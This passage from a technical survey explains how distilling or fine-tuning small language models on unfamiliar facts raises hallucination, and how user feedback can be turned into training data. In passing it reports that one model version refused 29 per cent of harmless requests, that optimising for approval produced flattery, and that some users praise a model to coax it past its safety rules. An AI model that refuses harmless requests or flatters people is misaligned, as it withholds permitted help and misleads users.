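| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models had mainly learned style from the broad conversations. The share of their answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent, the same as ChatGPT's. When asked a technical question about reinforcement learning, the best imitation model used the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but nearly all of the content was wrong.

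The fall from 17 to 10 does not prove that the model forgot facts, because the test accepts only exact matches and a model that has learned to chat may lose marks for a right answer in the wrong form. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training clashed with the test's format. The gain from short questions probably has a similar cause. The roughly 6,000 used in training were too few to cover many of the facts in the test, but enough to teach the model to answer briefly from what it already knew. The study shows clearly that raters can miss factual errors in a confident answer, but not that unfamiliar facts in the training data caused those errors.

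### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested that cause directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They took a large set of questions built from Wikidata and asked Google's PaLM 2-S each one 170 times, varying the example questions placed before it. They classed a fact as unknown to the model if the right answer never appeared, which was the case for about 36 per cent of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

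The model learned the answers it already knew faster than the ones it didn't. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known answers and few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had memorised all the answers, and its test accuracy had fallen from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent when half the facts were unknown. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5 to 25.8 per cent, and accuracy on facts that the original model had reliably got right fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent.

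A simple formula fitted the results across all the mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known answers that the model has learned, and *u* is the same share for unknown answers. If a tenth of the training set consists of unknown answers, memorising them lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven kinds of question that were missing from the training set. Training on where places are could cause mistakes about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to answer without a basis.

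They tested one model on short questions, with nothing else in the fine-tuning data. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, have since found the same effect in Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered 78.0 per cent of held-out questions that it had reliably answered before, compared with 95.8 per cent after fine-tuning on the known facts alone.

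### Forgetting and guessing

Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a habit of guessing is the main reason for this loss. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned both sets completely. Learning a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while learning codes never lowered it by more than 4. With 10,000 invented places, the losses were 10.3 points for realistic names and 2.1 for codes, and names that mixed the two styles caused losses in between.

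If the model were simply learning to answer regardless, codes should have done as much harm as names. If it were running out of room, a million codes should have displaced a lot. The explanation that fits is interference: learning that Bergadena is in Greece also nudges the answer for Milan, whose name the model represents in a similar way. Kaplan and colleagues express the risk of forgetting a fact as

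P(forget) ≈ *g*(*m* / (η√(*S*/*d*)))

where *m* is the margin by which the right answer beats its nearest rival, η is the learning rate, *S* is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old one, *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent a name, and *g* falls as its argument rises. A small student has a low *d*, and it holds rare facts by a thin margin, so on this account it should lose them first. The formula is an idealisation that ranks risks and does not predict how many facts a model will lose.

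The experiment measured forgetting, because it tested only questions the model had answered reliably beforehand. Guessing at questions the model could never answer is a separate risk. Kang and colleagues, whom Gekhman and colleagues cite, provide some evidence for it. They found that a fine-tuned model's response to an unfamiliar question resembled the responses it had learned for unfamiliar questions in training. If those were all confident answers, the model will also answer a user's unfamiliar questions confidently.

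Two other studies link distillation to misplaced confidence. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that standard distillation suppresses the uncertainty in a student's predictions instead of matching the teacher's, and that students distilled separately still differ considerably from one another. Two students of the same teacher could therefore confidently name different winners of the same prize. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists overconfident false statements among the typical failures of distilled students.

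### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made its students of R1 by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples of the larger model's reasoning. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared them with the models they were built on. Another language model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage correct before and after distillation:

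| Starting model | SimpleQA before | SimpleQA after | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 7.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 | 16.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

A reduction in size cannot explain these losses, since each model has as many parameters after distillation as before. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, lost by far the most, but one model is weak evidence for a trend.

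Long reasoning does not always reduce recall. R1, which learned to reason from written examples followed by reinforcement learning, scored higher than DeepSeek-V3, the model it came from. The score rose from 23.8 to 28.5 per cent on SimpleQA and from 76.8 to 79.0 per cent on TriviaQA. Models can also lose recall without a teacher. A 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi that learned long reasoning through reinforcement learning alone fell from 45.4 to 15.5 per cent on TriviaQA.

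Some of the errors may occur because a model gets stuck repeating the same flawed reasoning and fails to produce a fact it still holds. Yao and colleagues found such loops in 17.9 per cent of one distilled Qwen model's wrong answers on TriviaQA, compared with 5.8 per cent for a model that had gone through both stages of training. They found none in the Qwen models without reasoning training.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, used three other tests and found much larger losses. *TruthfulQA* (2021) consists of questions to which a model's training text makes a false answer likely, for example because the falsehood is popular. HalluQA is a Chinese test scored in the same way, and in the part of HaluEval that Li and Ng used, a model has to pick the correct one of two answers. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers, so the hallucination rate is 100 minus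 each figure:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 7B distilled from R1 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| Llama 8B distilled from R1 | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |

On TruthfulQA, the hallucination rate was 93.1 per cent for the distilled Qwen model and 63.3 per cent for the ordinary one. These figures probably overstate the loss of knowledge. Guessing between two answers would score about 50 per cent on HaluEval, so a score of 11.6 per cent suggests that many responses failed for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as not giving an answer in the required format. The two Qwen models also differ in more than distillation, because DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen2.5 7B specialised for maths.

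The last two rows help separate the effect of distillation from that of long reasoning. R1 is as large as V3 and was not distilled from a bigger model, yet it did worse on all three tests. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found the same in long answers. R1's hallucination rate was 10 points higher than V3's, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, had a rate 13 points higher than Qwen2.5 32B's. In Li and Ng's tests, QwQ-32B scored 23.2, 29.6 and 23.7 per cent, and the 32-billion-parameter student of R1 scored 19.7, 33.5 and 26.9. QwQ-32B learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, so at that size, how a model learned long reasoning made little difference.

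The 7- and 8-billion-parameter students lost more than R1 did, but it is still unclear whether learning from a teacher's text was the cause. Small models may cope worse with long reasoning, whoever wrote it. Settling this would require training the same small model to reason at length with and without a teacher's text, keeping everything else equal. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared released models and controlled none of the training.

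These losses are avoidable. Li and Ng trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason, rewarding correct answers and each sentence of reasoning that agreed with Wikipedia passages. Its HaluEval score rose from 48.0 to 83.0 per cent, and its score on a set of maths problems rose from 35.7 to 75.5. Chen and colleagues rewarded long answers for accuracy, detail and relevance together, which cut the hallucination rate by 23.1 points and increased the number of correct facts by 23 per cent. They needed all three rewards. In an early run, their model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with one line about him and a long list of true statements about immigration law.

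### Fewer omissions in legal summaries

A student can also copy a skill that requires no stored facts. Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026), in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, trained Qwen3 models on summaries of 1,000 Canadian court opinions written by a larger model. They tested the students on 1,049 other opinions in which experts had marked the key arguments. A language model then checked each key fact against the summary and recorded whether the summary had omitted it or got it wrong. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 as teacher, the percentages were:

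| Student's parameters | Omitted before | Omitted after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 55.9 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 43.7 | 22.4 | 11.8 | 10.9 |
| 4 billion | 31.8 | 19.8 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| 8 billion | 30.0 | 17.4 | 11.9 | 9.1 |

Omissions fell at every size, but errors rose in the smallest student. With GPT-5-mini as the teacher, errors rose to 14.4 per cent in the smallest student and from 11.8 to 13.8 per cent in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The two teachers wrote equally good summaries. Elaraby and colleagues suggest that the students learned more easily from Qwen3's summaries because its wording was already more predictable to them.

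The smallest student's summaries covered more key facts after distillation and contained more errors, but a smaller share of the covered facts were wrong. Before it, the summaries covered 44.1 per cent of the key facts, rightly or wrongly, and got 10.2 per cent of all key facts wrong, or about 23 per cent of those covered. Afterwards they covered 68.7 per cent and got 12.2 per cent wrong, or about 18 per cent of those covered. A lawyer reading a summary would still meet more false statements than before. The study covers one collection and one family of students, and the 2-point rise in errors is small, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

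### Filtering, abstention and source documents

A developer can keep unfamiliar facts out of the training answers by asking the student each question several times before training and dropping the questions it never gets right. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, accuracy at the best stopping point barely changed, and most of the damage from longer training disappeared. But dropping too many questions lowers accuracy. Training only on facts the model always got right gave 40.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 43.6 per cent for facts it got right some of the time. The developers of Llama 3 similarly matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pre-training.

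*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) sorts maths-style problems by sampling eight answers each from student and teacher, and warns that failing every one of a few attempts does not prove that the student lacks the ability. A student that gets a question right one time in 20 would fail all eight attempts about 66 per cent of the time. It would almost never fail all 170 attempts that Gekhman and colleagues used, but they needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their questions. Sorting questions this way also suits short answers best, because a page-long answer may contain 30 facts, of which the student knows 25.

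Developers who want the model to learn the new facts can limit the forgetting instead. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy. They then trained on everything, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new ones. In a more realistic test with 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with normal fine-tuning and 1.7 points with the frozen copy. The model trained with the frozen copy also followed instructions slightly better.

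Another option is to keep the unfamiliar questions and replace their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the training set in which half the facts were unknown. The percentages of all test questions work out as follows:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Passes through the data | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 5 to 10 | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
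| "I don't know" | 5 to 10 | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| The correct answer | 50 | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the best stopping point, the model lost one right answer for about every five wrong ones it avoided. That trade is good for a medical assistant but perhaps poor for a quiz game. The benefit also persisted through long training.

The "I don't know" labels have to mark the questions the student itself can't answer. A teacher that can name the winner of the Rosenblatt Award will never write "I don't know" when asked, so copying its refusals would teach the student to decline the questions the teacher can't answer. Students do learn to refuse from text, and Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models became less toxic as they learned to abstain the way ChatGPT does.

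Developers can also train the student on the documents behind the teacher's answers, so that it has a chance to learn the facts before it learns to state them. The evidence for this is indirect. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unknown answers slowly and concluded that they acquire most of their facts in pre-training, and the baseline in He and colleagues' work was still learning facts in mid-training. Neither study compared a student trained on the sources with one trained only on the answers. Training on documents could also cause interference, since a new town's name resembles old ones there too. The student would also need to be trained on each fact many times, so developers would have to write new text about the rarest ones.

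## Turning user feedback into training data

Once a student model is in use, the developer can collect people's reactions to its answers, discard the unusable ones, convert the rest into training examples and train a new version on them. If the new version does better than the current one in a comparison, the developer releases it and starts collecting again. The reactions can expose mistakes that the student copied from its teacher, which further distillation would not correct. But people react in order to finish their own work, so it often takes some effort to turn their reactions into useful training examples.

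### How often people react

Few users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVInfo, an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions. About 800 people a week ask it about 2,000 different questions. In three months they left 729 thumbs up and 495 thumbs down, which at that volume is about one rating for every 20 questions. The people who click are not a random sample, and Shukla and colleagues warn that dissatisfied users click more often, although likes outnumbered dislikes by about three to two in their own data. Most ratings come without a reason, and some of the reasons users give point to the wrong cause.

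Developers collect far more ratings when they assign people to rate answers. *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Arabic-language models from Qatar whose developers worked with 40 to 250 annotators at different stages. At their busiest, the annotators rated answers to up to 10,000 prompts a day. They could like or dislike each answer, and had to choose one of eight reasons for a dislike. They disliked about 13 per cent of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly because of factual errors, which the developers attribute to the small amount of text used to pre-train it. This figure is not comparable with the 40 per cent of ratings that were negative for NVInfo, because NVIDIA's employees rated only the answers they chose to. Both figures also miss any error that the rater did not recognise.

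Some services show two answers side by side and ask which is better. This produces a winner and a loser, but it takes time, and people often disagree. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared long answers about documents, taking 419 seconds per comparison on average. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method also produces a winner when both answers are wrong.

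In writing and coding tools, people edit the model's answer because they need to use it. An edit is the most informative signal because it contains the replacement text. How often people edit probably depends heavily on the tool. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) tested its methods on simulated users, so it doesn't show how often real users edit. Edits can also mislead, because a user may fix only the worst part or change a correct sentence to suit a personal style. An unedited answer may have been perfect, or the user may have given up on it.

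The most common signal is the user's next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled conversations from two public collections, LMSYS, which comes from a website where people test models against each other, and WildChat, which comes from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. They counted five kinds of feedback, which were repeating or rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, explaining how to correct it, asking for missing information, and praise. In 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of their 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

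Those figures overstate how much usable feedback a developer would find. The sample is small, every conversation in it continued past the first answer, and a request for more detail counts as negative feedback. Other researchers built WildFeedback by filtering WildChat for signs of dissatisfaction or correction, and kept only about 3 per cent of the conversations, according to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026).

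### Sorting the reactions

Before training, the developer has to remove personal details. NVIDIA's rules also restricted storing complete questions and answers, which made it harder for Shukla and colleagues to find out what had gone wrong.

Feedback is also hard to find in ordinary conversation. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label every message after the first. It found 36 per cent of the feedback, and 61 per cent of the messages it flagged were feedback. Human labellers agreed with each other much better, so the poor result came mainly from the model.

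Praise needs particular care because users sometimes praise a model for answering an improper request. Liu and colleagues found that, for this reason, the requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and used praise to encourage this. A developer who rewards every praised answer would train the model to comply with such requests.

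Many complaints apply only to the person who made them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the next person who asks for one may not want a vegan recipe. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a language model classified 47.9 per cent of the feedback in real conversations as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of its classifications.

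The mixture of examples can also teach a model unintended behavior. Fanar's preference data contained different amounts of Arabic and English, and the model began to answer some questions in whichever language was more common. Abbas and colleagues fixed this by balancing the two languages and adding answers in the wrong language as bad examples.

The same reaction can become several kinds of training example:

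| Signal | Training example | Ways to train on it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | A question with a good answer | Supervised training, KTO |
| Thumbs down | A question with a bad answer | KTO, or DPO if another model writes a better answer |
| Side-by-side choice | A better and a worse answer | Reward model, DPO |
| Edit | The new text, the old text and the amount of change | Supervised training, DPO, reinforcement learning |
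| Follow-up complaint | The old answer and a comment on it | Rewriting the answer, or learning from the comment directly |

### Supervised training and reward models

The simplest method is to train the student on approved or edited answers as ordinary text, with the usual next-token loss. An approved answer adds little if the student wrote it, because the student could already produce it. An edited answer can contain something new, such as the correct name of a prizewinner.

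The source of the training answers matters. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the logged answers in WildFeedback. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, fell from 58.1 to 51.2 per cent. Some of the answers came from older models weaker than Qwen3-4B, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

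A reward model makes a small number of judgements go further by learning to predict them. Given two answers, it assigns each a score, and the probability that people prefer answer A is

P(A beats B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ is again the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give a probability of σ(0.8), or 0.69. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made more probable. The student then writes answers to many questions, and reinforcement learning increases the probability of those that score well. To stop the student from drifting too far, training usually subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as an answer becomes more likely than it was for the original model.

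The reward model can score answers that no user has seen, but it learns only from what its raters noticed. If they liked confident answers about obscure prizes, it will score such answers highly. Optimising for approval can also cause wider harms, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

All of these methods can use edits. Misra and colleagues use the edited text as a target for supervised training and as the better answer in a preference pair with the original, and they use the amount of change as a penalty that reinforcement learning tries to reduce. If users fix only part of an answer, supervised training teaches the model the remaining faults, whereas preference training relies only on the edit being an improvement. The penalty can be larger for a problem of tone than for a factual error, because making an email more formal may change most of its tokens,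 while replacing one wrong name changes very few.

Misra and colleagues therefore train several models and choose between them during use. For each model *m*, the program computes

average edit cost of *m* − α√(log *t* / *N*(*m*))

where *t* is the number of questions so far, *N*(*m*) is how many of them model *m* answered, and α sets how much to experiment. It uses the model with the lowest value, so a model gets another chance if it has had few. In tests with two kinds of writing task and simulated users, this combination did better than any single method.

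### DPO and KTO with numbers

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs no reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer *y*, and let *p*₀(*y*) be the frozen copy's probability. The log-probability ratio is

*R*(*y*) = log(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))

When training starts, *R* is 0 for every answer. A ratio of +2 means that the answer has become about 7.4 times as likely, and −1 means that its probability has fallen to about 37 per cent of what it was. For a pair of answers, the loss is

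DPO loss = −log σ(β · [*R*(better) − *R*(worse)])

Before training, the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Suppose that after some training the better answer has a ratio of +2 and the worse one −1. With β = 0.1:

- the difference between the ratios is 2 − (−1) = 3
- multiplying by β gives 0.3
- σ(0.3) is 0.574
- the loss is −log 0.574, or 0.55

The setting β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. At β = 1, the same ratios would give a loss of 0.05 and this pair would hardly affect the model any more, while at β = 0.1 training continues to push the two answers apart.

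The loss depends only on the difference between the ratios. If the better answer had a ratio of −1 and the worse one −4, the loss would still be 0.55, even though the better answer had become less likely. This is a risk when two answers share most of their words, as an answer and its edited version do. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO could break down completely on pairs that differed by one small edit, and they used a related loss designed for such pairs.

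Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, works with single ratings. A developer with a thumbs up on one question and a thumbs down on another has no pair for DPO but can use both ratings here. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With reference point *z*, the losses are

liked answer: *w*₁ · [1 − σ(β*R*(*y*) − *z*)]

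disliked answer: *w*₂ · [1 − σ(*z* − β*R*(*y*))]

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ let the developer compensate for having more of one kind of rating than the other. With both weights at 1, β = 0.1 and *z* = 0, each loss starts at 0.5. A liked answer with a ratio of +2 then has a loss of 1 − σ(0.2), or 0.45. A disliked answer with a ratio of −1 has a loss of 1 − σ(0.1), or 0.475.

In the full method, *z* is an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. A liked answer counts as a gain only if its likelihood rises by more than this typical amount. If *z* rose to 0.1, the liked answer's loss would rise to 0.475 and the disliked answer's would fall to 0.45.

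Neither method is reliably better. Abbas and colleagues tried KTO and three other alternatives to DPO, and all four lowered Fanar's scores on automatic tests. But they had about 250,000 pairs, the kind of data DPO was designed for. A developer with only thumbs ratings would need to run a separate test.

### What a thumbs-down can teach

A thumbs-down marks an answer as bad without identifying a good one. Suppose a user asks who won the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award. The student gives one wrong name a probability of 0.30, another wrong name 0.20, and "Michio", which begins the correct answer, 0.0001. The user marks the first name as wrong, and training lowers its probability to 0.10. If nothing else changes the scores, the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion to their existing probabilities. The second wrong name rises to 0.26 and becomes the most likely answer, while "Michio"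 rises only to 0.00013.

If the right answer is one of 100,000 researchers, ruling out one name leaves 99,999. KTO can therefore teach the student to avoid an answer, or to decline if it already gives some probability to declining, but it cannot supply a fact the student lacks. For that, the developer needs the right answer from the user, a stronger model or a document. When users disliked an answer, Fanar's developers gave the question to larger models, used a judge model to choose the best new answer, and paired it with the old one for training. People who rated about 700 of these pairs agreed with the judge about 87 per cent of the time. The test used only questions on which users had disliked the original answer and the judge had also scored it low, so agreement on ordinary answers may be lower.

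Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much more useful a detailed complaint is. They planted errors in good answers to difficult, mostly technical questions. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database became an instruction to delete all accounts. They then asked models to improve the answers and counted how often the planted error disappeared:

| What the model learns about the error | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
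|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even the bare signal helped, and the smaller model benefited more at every level. But these models were revising an answer with the complaint in their context. The experiment did not train them, so it does not show that they would avoid the same error in a later conversation.

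### Does the content of a complaint help in training?

Liu and colleagues tested this directly and got mixed results. They took 20,000 conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, write new answers, either from the original question alone or from the question, the old answer and the complaint. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to randomly chosen questions, and used KTO on the original answers that users had praised or criticised. The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people and is scored out of 10, while WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

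| Training examples | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to questions that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

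Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench and poor ones on WildBench. With the LMSYS conversations, it again helped Vicuna on MT-Bench but not Mistral. Most of Mistral's improvement came from the stronger model's answers, whatever question they addressed, so distillation contributed more than feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model learns from complaints to guess at wishes the user has not stated, which could hurt on WildBench, where most requests are already clear.

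Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead. They repeated their revision test on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 70 per cent of cases without seeing the feedback and 89 per cent with it, while Qwen3-8B did so in 26 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. They then took the cases in which only the revision made with the feedback had resolved the complaint, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the revision made with the feedback in 34 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54 per cent of Qwen3-8B's.

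The judge seems to miss the same errors that the models miss. In the planted-error test, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right revision 72 per cent of the time on questions it had been unable to correct without help, and 88 per cent of the time on the others. Revisions made without feedback also contained more stylistic changes, which the judge tended to favour. Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that user feedback contains information that models lack and cannot get from distillation.

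Their evidence from real conversations is weaker than the headline figures suggest. A language model decided whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and its agreement with a human checker was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The bias they found could also explain only part of the earlier results. It fits a comparison in which Liu and colleagues had a reward model choose between two new answers to the same question. When the reward model did not see the complaint, it chose the answer written with the complaint just 19 per cent of the time. The bias is a less likely explanation for the WildBench scores, which come from new questions that nobody had complained about. The judge could be the reason Mistral lost 24 points there only if training on complaints improved its answers in ways that the judge consistently overlooked.

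### Learning from comments and logs directly

Turning a comment into a single score loses much of what it contained. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that a correct but wordy answer and a concise one full of typos might both score 0.8. Their method puts the comment in front of the question and trains the model to write the answer the comment was about. When the model is in use, the developer puts an approving comment in front of each question. In pilot experiments, this matched or outperformed strong score-based methods.

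Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's next message as a hint to the same model. One of their examples is a user who asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains that the answer should have been one word. The training program computes the probability of each token in that answer twice, with and without the complaint in view:

signal for token *i* = log *p*(*yᵢ* | question, complaint) − log *p*(*yᵢ* | question)

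The model assigns a lower probability to the words after "YES" when it is given the complaint, so training makes them less likely. This is on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher, and the teacher differs from the student only in having the user's reaction in its context. If the user's next message is about something else, the training signal is close to zero.

They trained several models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. AlpacaEval is a test of general requests in which a language model picks the better of two answers, and Arena-Hard's hard prompts are mostly maths and coding:

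| Model and training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, after learning from follow-ups | 51.9 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, after learning from follow-ups | 46.1 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, after supervised training on logged answers | 18.9 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

The 8-billion-parameter model improved on everything, while the 4-billion-parameter one got much better at general requests and slightly worse at hard prompts. The researchers suspect that smaller models interpret follow-up messages less reliably. When tuned on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead of filtered ones, the 8-billion-parameter model gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on hard prompts.

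As in other on-policy distillation, the training signal covers only tokens that the student wrote. If a user replies that the award went to Michio Sugeno, training will discourage the wrong name but won't directly make "Michio" more likely. Supervised training on the user's correction would, but then the developer has to trust the user.

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that question of trust. A correction that differs greatly from the model's predictions may be new knowledge or a mistake, and the model cannot distinguish the two. Their system, UNO, has the model turn each complaint into rules, such as "use accessible, non-technical news style". The model rewrites its answer to follow the rules, which creates a preference pair. UNO then groups similar conversations and measures how much the users' rules differ from those the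 model would have predicted. If they are close, UNO trains a small add-on to the model with DPO and checks the result before use. If they are far apart, or the check fails, it leaves the main model unchanged and trains a separate critic to suggest revisions.

UNO scored above the original model in all eight combinations of four task groups and two models, which had 8 and 14 billion parameters. DPO on the same pairs, without the grouping and checks, scored below the original in five of the eight, as did supervised training. In the worst case, DPO reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 46.5 to 32.6. Most of these conversations involved simulated users, but UNO also did best on a set of conversations with real users. A user's correction of an obscure fact would probably fall among the distant cases, so a cautious system like this would be unlikely to store it in the main model's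 parameters.

More detailed ratings can also give a better signal. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to choose between two answers and mark the passages they liked and disliked in each, which took only 9 per cent longer than choosing alone. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote its own answers one disliked passage at a time. Based on ratings from human comparisons, a version trained on these revisions would beat one trained on side-by-side choices about 73 per cent of the time. The margin of error is wide because the test had only 263 comparisons. The annotators were also reading carefully for the study, which ordinary users may not do.

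### Comparing the new version with the old

Fanar's developers tested each candidate model on automatic benchmarks and on 555 sets of prompts, mostly from their users' messages. Raters compared the candidate's answers with the current version's, and only candidates that improved on both measures went on to further testing with users. The measures can conflict, as when a final round of training on a small, high-quality set of examples slightly lowered the benchmark scores but noticeably reduced the share of answers that users disliked.

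A comparison of that size can detect only fairly large improvements, because a win rate based on 555 independent choices has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Successive versions of a released model often differ by less. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) follows 15 production versions of a conversational model over about a year. For the six versions with published human comparisons, people preferred the new version to the previous one between 50.2 and 52.5 per cent of the time. Distinguishing a win rate of 51.3 per cent from an even split would take about 6,000 comparisons.

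Reward models gave the same six versions higher win rates than people did, between 53.6 and 57.6 per cent, so a developer relying on them alone would have expected more progress than people noticed. An overall win rate can also hide a specific fault. People preferred version 5 to version 4 in 52 per cent of comparisons, but version 5 refused 29 per cent of harmless requests on the developers' internal tests, up from 17 per cent for version 4. A developer therefore needs separate tests for the abilities that matter, including recall of rare facts, which none of these comparisons measured.

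After the comparison, the developer usually releases the new version to a small group of users, watches the ratings, speed and error rates, and keeps the old version ready in case of problems. Shukla and colleagues recommend this staged release because one bad update to NVInfo could affect more than 30,000 employees.

### Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA

NVInfo is the best-documented case in which user feedback guided the replacement of a large deployed model with a small tuned one. When a user asks NVInfo a question, a router decides which of seven specialised sources should handle it, such as company policies, holidays or the cafeteria menu. The system then rephrases the question for searching, retrieves documents, and uses a model to write an answer from them. Llama 3.1 70B did both the routing and the rephrasing.

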